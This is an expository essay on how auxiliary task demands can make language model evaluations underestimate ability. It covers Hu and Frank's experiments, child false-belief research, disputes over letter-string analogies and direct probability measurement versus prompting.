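# Auxiliary task demands and the gap between competence and performance in language models

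## Competence, performance and task demands

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires other than the ability it is meant to measure. Developmental psychologists use the idea to explain why young children fail tests of abilities they may already have. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to language models, because a model that scores low may likewise lack the ability, or may have it and fail at some other part of the test.

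### One sentence pair, two tests

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A base model is trained only to make this prediction. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions, converse or reason. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used only base models. One of their test items pairs "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs". These sentences form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one feature and only one of them is grammatical.

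One way to test a model on the pair is direct probability measurement. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the next-word probabilities along it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Both sentences begin with "Rachelle had bought that", so the probabilities of those four words cancel in the comparison. The result depends mainly on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "chair" or "chairs" as the next word, and slightly on the probability it assigns to the full stop afterwards. The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, without being asked a question.

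The other way is to ask the model a question about language, which is called a metalinguistic prompt. Hu and Frank ask which of two numbered sentences is more grammatically correct in English and tell the model to answer 1 or 2. They then compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word. To pass, the model has to use the instruction, compare two sentences and turn the result into a numeral. Guessing would give 50%, the chance level, in either format. Because Hu and Frank show every pair in both orders, a model that always favours "1" scores exactly 50%, however well it separates "chair" from "chairs" when predicting text.

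They also contrast production with forced choice. In production, the researcher scores the answer the model generates, while in forced choice the researcher checks which of a fixed set of answers the model assigns the highest probability. Both formats draw on the same next-word probabilities, but in forced choice the right answer only has to be more probable than the listed alternatives, whereas in production it competes with everything else the model could write.

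The demand gap is a model's score on an ability under the less demanding format minus its score on the same ability under the more demanding one. Hu and Frank measure most of their gaps in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)) for an accuracy p. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 60% to 80% and a rise from 88% to 95% are both slightly under 1.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Competence, as Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), is a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar of a language. Performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge in practice, under the influence of limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue. For example, a speaker can lose track of a long sentence while still knowing the grammar.

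Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction between competence and performance without the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a language model and which critics might object assumes a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while a competent student who panics can perform badly. Judging ability from a score can therefore overestimate or underestimate it, but Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models almost always guard only against overestimating it.

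The restatement avoids one troublesome word but depends heavily on two others, "ideal conditions". Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who cannot solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. Most teachers would accept that the paper removed an obstacle. A calculator in an arithmetic exam, however, would do the arithmetic that the exam is meant to test. The definition gives no criterion for distinguishing help that removes an obstacle from help that does the tested task.

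### The false-belief test

Child psychologists have argued over this problem for decades, mostly about one test. In the early 1980s, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard with his mother and then goes to the playground. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it when he came home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi falsely believes the chocolate is still there. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds.

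A three-year-old who points to the green cupboard may not understand that people can believe false things, or may struggle with the task's other demands, which include following a story, understanding the question and holding back the first answer that comes to mind, where the chocolate really is. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes an experiment in which Setoh and colleagues tried to remove some of these demands. In the story, Emma puts an apple in one of two containers, and her brother takes it away entirely while she is gone, so no true location competes with the right answer. Practice questions during the story let the children get used to answering "where" by pointing at a picture. Under these conditions, 2.5-year-olds pointed to the correct container reliably more often than chance. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) reach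 a similar conclusion for children from three to six in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, where the younger children pass as often as the older ones when their own knowledge does not interfere.

*Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) sets out three rival views of what such passes show. Nativists hold that even infants have the full concept of belief and fail the spoken test for extraneous reasons, such as its language and the need to suppress a response. Two-systems theorists think infants have a fast, basic way of tracking other people's mental states and acquire the full concept later. Conceptual-change theorists hold that the concept itself emerges at around four. Children start to pass many outwardly different belief tasks at about the same age, which supports this last view because it would be a strange coincidence if each task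 had been hard for its own extraneous reasons.

Later studies have cast doubt on the boldest claims, which are about infants. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated a well-known eye-tracking experiment with 160 two-year-olds and two of the original researchers on the team. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the agent's action. Wenzel and colleagues failed to reproduce another influential result, in which 17-month-olds had seemed to use an adult's false belief to work out which toy she wanted. In their study, only adults showed any understanding of false belief on the task, so this supposedly easier test may underestimate children who can pass the spoken one. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested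 something simpler, whether people anticipate an agent's action differently depending on whether she knows a fact. The 703 adults did and the 521 toddlers did not, and the researchers leave open whether this reflects the toddlers' competence or their performance. These findings do not bear on the pointing experiment with 2.5-year-olds, which uses a different method.

A test with fewer demands is an improvement only if passing it still requires the ability in question. In one experiment, an adult tugged at an empty box, and infants helped her by opening the box that held her toy, apparently because they understood her mistake. Wenzel and colleagues describe a version by Priewasser and colleagues in which the adult tugged at a third box that had been empty all along. Her false belief no longer explained her action, but the infants still opened the box with the toy, so passing the original test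 may not have required them to understand that belief.

### What makes a demand auxiliary

Hu and Frank define a task demand as a feature of a task that creates challenges unrelated to the ability being measured. They distinguish demands from difficulty using arithmetic. Larger numbers or a wider range of operations make the arithmetic itself harder. Presenting the sums as word problems or pictures changes the demands but not the arithmetic, and may even help if it introduces familiar content. A test with low demands is "purer" rather than more lenient. Whether a demand is auxiliary therefore depends on the ability being measured. For example, the wording of a word problem is an auxiliary demand in a test of addition, but understanding it is what a reading test measures.

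Hu and Frank call their conception of task demands informal. They can appeal to memory, attention and inhibition when discussing children, and psychologists know a good deal about how these develop. For models, they judged demands to be low when a format resembled the training objective, as probability measurement does, or when it narrowed the possible answers, as forced choice does.

Millière and Rathkopf offer something closer to a criterion. A feature of a task is a demand if it actually lowers performance, and the demand is auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. They think metalinguistic prompts meet both conditions, since a system could track grammaticality without being able to make judgements about it. Only an experiment can show whether a feature lowers performance, and the result may differ between a person and a model. Independence depends on how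 one defines the ability.

If lower performance is part of what "demand" means, then demanding formats lower scores by definition. The empirical claim in Hu and Frank's paper is that this gap in scores is widest for small and briefly trained models.

Millière and Rathkopf add two auxiliary factors that do not come from the wording or format of a test. The first is limited computation at test time. A model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of processing, and the same model may succeed if it can first write out intermediate steps. They illustrate this with an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer,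 "glow sticks". The second factor is interference between mechanisms. Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) can form a general procedure for the task and still give wrong answers, because input–output pairs they memorised earlier continue to influence the output, whatever the test format.

### A disputed case: letter strings

If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l changes to i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, beat the average undergraduate on most types of these letter-string analogies. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response: Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, countered with a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n. In this alphabet b f z t changes to b f z n, because n comes after t.

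Lewis and Mitchell (2024) extended this work in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% right, while GPT-3 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, got 49% and 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when the alphabet wasn't the normal one. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models lack the robust, general analogical reasoning that people have.

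In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) attribute language models' errors on shuffled-alphabet problems to difficulty with counting. They argue that solving these problems requires converting letters into positions in a list, and language models were known to count badly. Citing Hu and Frank, they treat counting as an auxiliary demand. When they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, it used code unprompted to look up positions, and its accuracy rose to about the human level. The most telling results came from ten problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two letters. GPT-4 solved only the one where it used code to measure the step. In the other nine, it treated the step as one letter.

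Lewis and Mitchell reply that solving these problems requires only understanding what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet provided, not knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had also tested whether the models could find a letter's neighbours. Where the shuffling had moved one of the letters, GPT-4 named the next letter 100% of the time and the previous one 97% of the time. It made no errors with the symbol alphabets. Yet the models' scores dropped most on the symbol problems, the simplest of which required only a single step forwards or backwards. If GPT-4 could take that step when asked, an inability to count is a poor explanation for its failures there. Millière and Rathkopf are more sympathetic to Webb and colleagues. They point out that people, too, must keep track of how many steps to take, and can glance back at the alphabet while they do it. This defence is more convincing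 for problems that require steps of two than for those that require steps of one.

In the coding experiment, Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas the version with code typically reasoned at length first. This weakens the comparison, because the two versions differed in how much computation they could use as well as in counting aids, and Millière and Rathkopf treat computation as a separate auxiliary factor. Code also didn't help with every type of problem. By Webb and colleagues' error counts, the version with code missed one of 20 successor problems, but it missed 14 of 20 sorting problems and all 20 that asked it to repair a faulty sequence. Many of these errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example, as many human errors do.

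A test of whether counting lowers performance would have to compare models given code without written reasoning, written reasoning without code, both, and neither. Printing each letter's position beside it would be a simpler aid. If counting is the obstacle, scores should recover with the positions alone, and a model should fail the same problems on which it miscounts when asked only to count. If written reasoning alone restores the scores, the obstacle was computation. If models still fail with both aids, that would support Lewis and Mitchell.

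Such an experiment would not settle whether the task demand is independent of the ability being tested. Both sides agree that arithmetic is not part of analogical reasoning, and Lewis and Mitchell quote the domain's inventors in support. They disagree about what a shuffled alphabet tests. Webb and colleagues treat working out positions in the new order as a separate task that comes before the analogy. Lewis and Mitchell consider applying "next" to an unfamiliar order to be the abstraction they set out to measure, so by their definition a model that cannot do it lacks part of the ability.

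## The Hu and Frank experiments

Hu and Frank assume that a model's score depends on both the ability a test is meant to measure and the model's capacity to handle the test's format, and that weaker models have less of this capacity. A demanding format should therefore lower a weak model's score more than a strong model's, and the demand gap should shrink as models improve. Their null hypothesis is that a weak model does equally badly under every format.

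The prediction can't hold for the weakest models. A model that lacks the ability entirely fails under both formats, so any gap it shows comes from guessing. The gap should appear once models can pass the easier test and disappear once they can pass the harder one too. Hu and Frank looked for the disappearance, and they excluded models as small as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, because they wanted models that performed reasonably well.

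### Four abilities, each tested twice

The experiments used 13 open base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters: five Pythia models, three Llama-2 models, two OLMo models, two Gemma models and Mistral 7B. Hu and Frank tested four abilities, two by both production and forced choice, and the other two by both metalinguistic prompts and direct probability measurement.

For analogical reasoning they used digit matrices, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed as a text version of a classic visual intelligence test. The model has to fill the last cell of a grid:

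```
[5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7]
[8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2]
[1 2 2] [5 2 7] [
```

The answer is 8 2 3. In each row, the left-hand digits are 5, 8 and 1 and the right-hand digits are 2, 3 and 7, both in varying order, while the middle digit stays the same. In production, the model writes digits until it closes the bracket. In forced choice, the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to eight candidate answers, which it never sees as a list. The wrong candidates include cells copied from the grid and versions of the right answer with a digit changed or the digits reordered.

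Reflective reasoning means overriding a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people give the intuitive answer, $3. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) describes the problem set, which has 50 variants of each of three such puzzles. Hu and Frank read the models' free answers and labelled each one correct, intuitive or neither. For the forced choice, they compared only the correct and intuitive answers, using the average log probability per token because the two can differ in length.

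Hu and Frank rank forced choice as less demanding than production, partly by analogy with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. Language models have no speech muscles, and Hu and Frank acknowledge that the analogy might fail for systems built to generate text. Their other reason is that the right answer competes with fewer alternatives in forced choice.

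The word prediction test uses passages from the LAMBADA dataset, where the last word of each passage can be predicted only from the whole passage. One describes a breakfast of toast and fruit under a tree and ends "It almost made up for the lack of", with "coffee" as the missing word. Both formats use the log probability of "coffee" as the next word for the score. In the direct format, the prompt is just the passage. In the metalinguistic format, the prompt asks what word is most likely to come next, gives the passage and ends with the label "Prediction:". Hu and Frank treat the direct measurement as the ground truth about the model's predictions because it is so close to what the model was trained to do.

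The earlier example of "chair" and "chairs" illustrates the grammaticality test. Most of its minimal pairs come from BLiMP, a standard collection from which Hu and Frank sampled 650.

### Results

Hu and Frank tested the prediction by fitting regressions with an interaction between model size and format, which measures whether extra size helps more under one format than the other. They allowed each model family its own baseline and trends.

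| Ability | More demanding format | Less demanding format | Chance level, more / less demanding | Interaction of size and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Production | Forced choice, 8 answers | near 0% / 12.5% | z = 2.631, p = 0.009 |
| Reflective reasoning | Production | Forced choice, 2 answers | near 0% / 50% | not significant |
| Word prediction | Metalinguistic prompt | Direct measurement | none | t = 7.654, p = 0.005 |
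| Grammaticality | Metalinguistic prompt | Direct measurement | 50% / 50% | z = 1.995, p = 0.0461 |

The gap tended to shrink with size in all four domains, but the interaction was significant in only three. The grammaticality result is the weakest of the three and would miss the threshold if it were lowered from 0.05 to 0.0125, a standard correction for running four tests. The word prediction result has a very large t-value, but a p-value of 0.005 at that t implies only about three degrees of freedom, in an experiment with many passages but only five model families.

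Pythia's gap stayed roughly flat across sizes in both comparisons of production with forced choice and in grammaticality, where OLMo's was also flat. Neither family did appreciably better than chance when asked which sentence was grammatical. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia may differ because it was trained on about a tenth as much text, and that its gap might start to shrink at larger sizes. That may be right, but Pythia is the best test of size alone, because it is the only family with five sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. Gemma 7B was trained on three times as much text as Gemma 2B. Mistral has only one size, so it can't show a trend. The shrinking gap in grammaticality therefore depends largely on five models, two Gemma and three Llama-2.

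The training experiment avoids some of these problems because it follows a single model. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at ten checkpoints (copies saved during training) on analogies and word prediction. They skipped the other two abilities because even the finished model did poorly on the demanding formats. The interaction between training steps and format was significant for both analogies (z = 2.639, p = 0.008) and word prediction (t = 24.41, p < 0.0001). In word prediction, the direct score rose quickly and levelled off, while the metalinguistic score kept climbing. This is the paper's clearest case of a model having an ability before it can show it when asked a question. In analogies, forced-choice accuracy at first rose faster than production accuracy, so the gap in percentage points widened.

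Each metalinguistic task used a single prompt wording, so the results can't separate the effect of asking a question from the effect of how it was worded. A clumsy prompt might lower small models' scores the most. The direction of the gap can also vary. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) reports that forced-choice prompting beat sentence probabilities by a wide margin in the larger Gemma 4 models.

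Hu and Frank also gave the models no worked examples, leaving few-shot tests to later work. Base models may need such examples to work out what the task is. Hagendorff and Fabi tested a post-trained version of GPT-3 on 200 questions, made up of the reflection problems and some trick questions. It got 10.5% right without examples and 77.5% with 45 solved examples in the prompt. Some of that gain may come from copying a solution method, since the reflection problems within each type are very alike, but the model also improved on the trick questions, which share no such method.

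### Guessing can produce a shrinking gap

A model can score higher in forced choice than in production without having an ability that production hides. An imaginary small model that has no ability to solve digit matrices and picks among the eight answers at random would score 12.5% in forced choice. If it scored 1% in production, where it has to generate the digits itself, its demand gap would be 2.65 in log odds. A larger model with some ability might score 50% and 35%, a gap of only 0.62. The gap would then shrink as Hu and Frank predict, even though the small model had no hidden ability.

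The usual correction for guessing is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the accuracy and c is the chance level. It changes the small model's accuracy from 12.5% to 0% and the large model's from 50% to 43%. The small model then has essentially no gap and the large model has a gap of 8 points, which reverses the trend. Hu and Frank compare uncorrected accuracies, so their significant result for analogies is open to this objection.

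The problem is worse with two answer choices. A model that guesses gets 50% in forced choice, and if it gets nothing right in production, its gap in log odds is infinite. This happened with Pythia 1B on the reflection problems, so Hu and Frank had to leave it off their graph. They report that the small models only slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, and much more strongly preferred answers that were neither. Guessing would produce a similar pattern.

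The larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer, so their forced-choice scores were *worse*. The gap in reflective reasoning thus shrank partly because the supposedly easier test became harder. A small model that doesn't favor the intuitive $3 has no intuitive answer to override, so its preference for $1.50 is poor evidence of reflection. Hagendorff and Fabi similarly found that some weak models, when generating their own answers, got puzzles right by repeating a number from the question. For example, if 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms, 5 cleaners also take 2 hours to clean 5 rooms, so a model that repeats the 2 is correct.

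The guessing problem does not affect the grammaticality comparison, because chance is 50% under both formats. It does not affect word prediction either, because the model has no set of answers to guess from and is scored on the probability of the same word each time. Results in these two domains are therefore better evidence for hidden ability than the comparisons of production with forced choice.

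### Percentage points or log odds

Whether a gap shrinks can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small model scores 90% under the less demanding format and 60% under the more demanding one, while a large model scores 99% and 93%. The gap shrinks from 30 to 6 percentage points, but in log odds it grows from 1.79 to 2.01.

Both calculations are correct. The demanding format raises the small model's errors per hundred answers from 10 to 40, an increase of 30, and the large model's from 1 to 7, an increase of only 6. But the small model's errors quadruple, while the large model's increase sevenfold. Percentage points measure how many more errors a format causes, and log odds are the better choice for comparing relative odds.

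Log odds therefore make Hu and Frank's prediction harder to confirm near the top of the scale and easier to confirm near the bottom, where weak models' production scores often fall. Suppose a small model scores 15% in forced choice and 1% in production, and a large one scores 60% and 40%. The gap is larger for the large model in percentage points (20 versus 14) but smaller in log odds (0.81 versus 2.86).

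In word prediction, too, the effect of task demands can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the probability of "coffee" rises from 0.5 in a weaker model to 0.8 in a stronger one in the direct format, and from 0.05 to 0.3 in the metalinguistic format. The gap between formats then falls from 2.30 to 0.98 in log probability but rises slightly, from 0.45 to 0.50, in probability. Log probability is a natural choice because training improves it, but a claim that task demands reduce weak models' performance more is safest when it holds on both scales.

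### Is choosing easier than producing?

Forced choice is assumed to be less demanding than production, but other researchers had already argued for something like the reverse. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each task had one version that required generating an answer and another that required choosing among candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at generating answers but worse at choosing them. The researchers conclude that models acquire generation more effectively than understanding, whereas people usually find generation harder.

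Hu and Frank reply that the result may come from the deliberately hard wrong answers among the options. On XSUM, a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong answers were easy and 19% when they were hard. But West and colleagues constructed hard wrong answers for only two of the language datasets, so this can't explain the result on most of the ten.

A better reply is that the two papers measure different things. The paradox is about how models compare with people, so a model could choose better than it generates and still fit the paradox, as long as people are better still at choosing. The image models in the same study were less accurate than people at choosing, but they were more accurate at choosing than at generating.

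The tasks also differ. Many of the generation tasks, such as continuing a conversation, have more than one good answer, and human judges accepted any that worked, whereas the choice version had one right option. A digit matrix has one right answer in both formats. "Choosing" can also mean two different procedures. Hu and Frank compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without listing them in the prompt. A model that must choose from a list in its prompt has to read the options, keep them apart and name one. Small models often score close to random on such lists, as *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) reports, so the list itself can be a demand.

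Later studies have given models the same questions with and without answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, and the mean accuracy of 11 frontier models fell from 66% to 51%. Correcting for guessing would lower the 66% to about 55%, so guessing could account for most of the average fall. It can't explain most of the fall in the best score, from 91% to 77%, because the correction would lower the 91% only to 88%. Besides removing obstacles, options may also allow shortcuts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that these shortcuts let a model pass without being able to produce the answer.

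Guessing explains much less of the gap in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which tested 18 open models' knowledge of mythology. The models averaged 67% when choosing among ten options and 26% when answering freely. This looks like a real demand gap, but it counts against the prediction that such gaps shrink as models grow, because larger models did not close it.

The closest later counterpart to the digit matrices gives mixed results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested models on 200 text matrices, with either eight answer options or none. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% with options to 38.5% without, and Grok 4 Fast fell from 69% to 55.5%. GPT-5 rose from 54% to 60.5%, though with 200 items a difference that small could be noise. Switching off written reasoning, in models that allowed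 it, improved multiple-choice scores, apparently because long reasoning gave the wrong options more chances to mislead the model.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, come closer to showing an ability that models' written answers hide. They asked models to write like someone from a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930. They then took each model's poor answers and had the same model choose between its own answer and a genuine historical one. Reasoning models rejected their own answers 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers note that this seems to conflict with West and colleagues, and suggest that either historical imitation is unusually easy to criticise or reasoning models have changed the balance between producing text and judging it. However, the models may have needed only to recognise the style of machine-written prose, which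 is easier than knowing what someone of the period would have written.

Judging can still be the harder task, even for very strong models. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models mathematics problems to solve and solutions to grade. The models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. Some of the solutions they graded had the right answer but flawed reasoning, for example with the steps shuffled or an essential step missing. The share of these that the models recognised as flawed ranged from 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) to 83.4% (Claude Fable 5). People solved 80.8% of an easier set of problems and recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions.

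A correct final answer seems to contribute to the models' mistakes. They did well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. In four open models, the researchers replaced the internal activity at the correct answer with activity from a wrong answer, and the verdict flipped in more than half of the cases the model had misjudged. The task demand here is to disregard an answer the model recognizes as correct, much as a child in the false-belief test has to disregard where the chocolate really is.

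This rules out the broader assumption that recognising good work is always less demanding than producing it, but it doesn't refute Hu and Frank, whose forced choice never asks a model to grade anything. The two scores also may not measure the same ability. Sun and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the final answer was correct, but asked the models to grade every step. A model that skips steps in its own solutions could still score almost perfectly as a solver, while the same habit could make it score poorly as a grader. Grading every step of the models' own solutions would show how much of the gap remains.

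## Which measurement shows what a model knows

Hu and Frank treated direct measurement as the ground truth about a model's word predictions. The case for doing so comes from an earlier paper, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), which compared direct measurement with metalinguistic prompts in three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Five of the six models were post-trained, so they had at least some practice in following instructions.

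The four tasks were progressively less like next-word prediction. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better sentence of a minimal pair. Each task came with three kinds of prompt. In the simplest, the sentence came last, so the model continued directly from it. In the most complex, the question came between the sentence and the answer. The third kind was an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant".

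Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave the best score. Prompted answers correlated less with these direct measurements the further the task or prompt moved from plain prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a metalinguistic prompt cannot show that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge. They propose that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, competence lies in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences and performance in its answers to prompts.

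One difficulty with measuring competence by the probability of a bare sentence is that a prompted answer is a next-word probability too. The same network computes the probability of "chairs" after "Rachelle had bought that" and the probability of "1" after a question about two sentences. Nothing in the computation shows that only the first reflects competence. The proposal therefore needs a separate argument that the probability of a bare sentence is the better guide to grammar.

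### Two objections from linguists

*Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. Katzir argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects what it knows, so every failure is a gap in its competence. People who stumble over a sentence can recover with more time, he says, but extra time doesn't help a language model. Hu and Levy reply that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains examples or when they can write out their reasoning first. Katzir's claim about time is also less plausible now that developers train models to reason at length before answering. Models do compute probabilities without slips of attention, but this doesn't support his view, because a model that always favours "1" can fail consistently without those failures being evidence about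 its grammar.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models scored near chance on some tasks, gave unstable answers and tended to answer "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-evaluated the models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to sentences in minimal pairs, and found that the models matched human judgments well. They point out that someone can produce well-formed sentences without being able to state the rules.

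Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that using sentence pairs changes the task. The original test required a judgement of one sentence, while the new one requires a choice of the better of two, and needs extra sentences to make up the pairs. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025) adds that a model does not recognise a sentence as ungrammatical just by assigning it a low probability, and that people supply this interpretation.

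Both sides are partly right about the yes-bias. A model that answers "yes" to everything fails the original test, even if it is consistently more confident in that answer when the sentence is good. Comparing the two sentences of a pair would reveal that the model distinguishes them. But people can judge a sentence by itself, and a comparison can't show that a model can do this.

### The gap narrows with size

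Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, ran both kinds of test in 101 languages, using minimal pairs that differ in agreement between a subject and its verb or participle. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the demand gap for Gemma 3 base models fell from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. Since no score can exceed 100%, the 1B model got at most 52.7% when prompted, which is close to guessing. The 27B model scored 98.6% when tested directly, so it scored about 91.6% when prompted. Nearly all the change came from the prompted score, as Hu and Frank's account predicts. The gap also shrinks when measured in log odds.

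In the 36 languages with the least text, the post-trained Gemma 3 models had a small gap at every size, 0.035 at 1B and 0.047 at 27B. This doesn't show that the prompt is easy in those languages, because a model that scores 55% directly and guesses when prompted can't have a gap much larger than 5 points, however demanding the prompt is.

### Prompting overtakes direct measurement

If direct measurement shows a model's competence, and larger models get better at reporting that competence, the gap should shrink towards zero as models grow but not go past it.

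Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs. They used eight prompt wordings, so the result doesn't depend on one badly worded question. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better under direct measurement, while those with 70 billion or more did better when prompted.

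The two methods also disagreed about which pairs were hard. Song and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for coincidence:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose prompting and direct measurement each pick the right sentence in 90% of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A κ of 0 means no agreement beyond this 82%, and a κ of 1 means complete agreement. Song and colleagues found a κ of about 0.25, which in this example means the methods agree on 86.5% of pairs. Prompting would then be wrong on only about a third of the pairs that direct measurement gets wrong.

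In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) found the reversal in much smaller models. They rebuilt the BLiMP pairs with common, rare and very rare words, and scored them by the probability of the bare sentence, by its probability after the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", and by a yes/no question. For the question, they checked whether "yes" was more probable for the good sentence than for the bad one, so a model biased towards "yes" could still pass.

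| Model | Bare sentence | Sentence after statement | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 77.9% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, post-trained | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |

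The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with far fewer than 70 billion parameters, already does better on the question. The crossover therefore doesn't happen at a fixed model size. It depends on the sentences, the wording and the scoring. It also depends on the model's training, since Gemma 4 E4B is not much smaller than Qwen2.5-7B but scores close to chance.

In Gemma 4 31B, post-training raised the yes/no score by 7 points and lowered the bare-sentence score by more than 18. Across Chen and Jumelet's 101 languages, the model's direct score also fell after post-training, from 85.6% to 76.1%, while its prompted score fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%. The gap turned negative because the direct score fell, not because the model got better at answering. White and Arase write that post-training consistently lowers direct accuracy, but Llama 3.1 70B improved slightly in their results.

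### Do probabilities have demands of their own?

One explanation of the reversal is that the probability of a sentence depends on much besides its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work out how much this matters. In their model, a speaker starts with a message m and usually puts it into words correctly, but makes an error with a small probability ε. If K different errors are possible, then for a grammatical sentence and a version of it with one error,

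P(good) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(bad) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second leaves K/ε. The probability of the message cancels, so the good sentence should be more probable even if it is about something very unlikely. Hu and Levy's proposal needed this separate argument, which holds only when both sentences express the same message. "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". A model that assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence here has not necessarily missed the error.

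Critics such as Leivada have also argued that if probability reflects grammar, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts no such threshold, because unpaired sentences have different messages. When they drew good and bad sentences at random, the good one scored higher at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency, compared with around 80% for matched pairs. This explains why probability is a poor basis for judging single sentences, but leaves open whether models can judge them in some other way.

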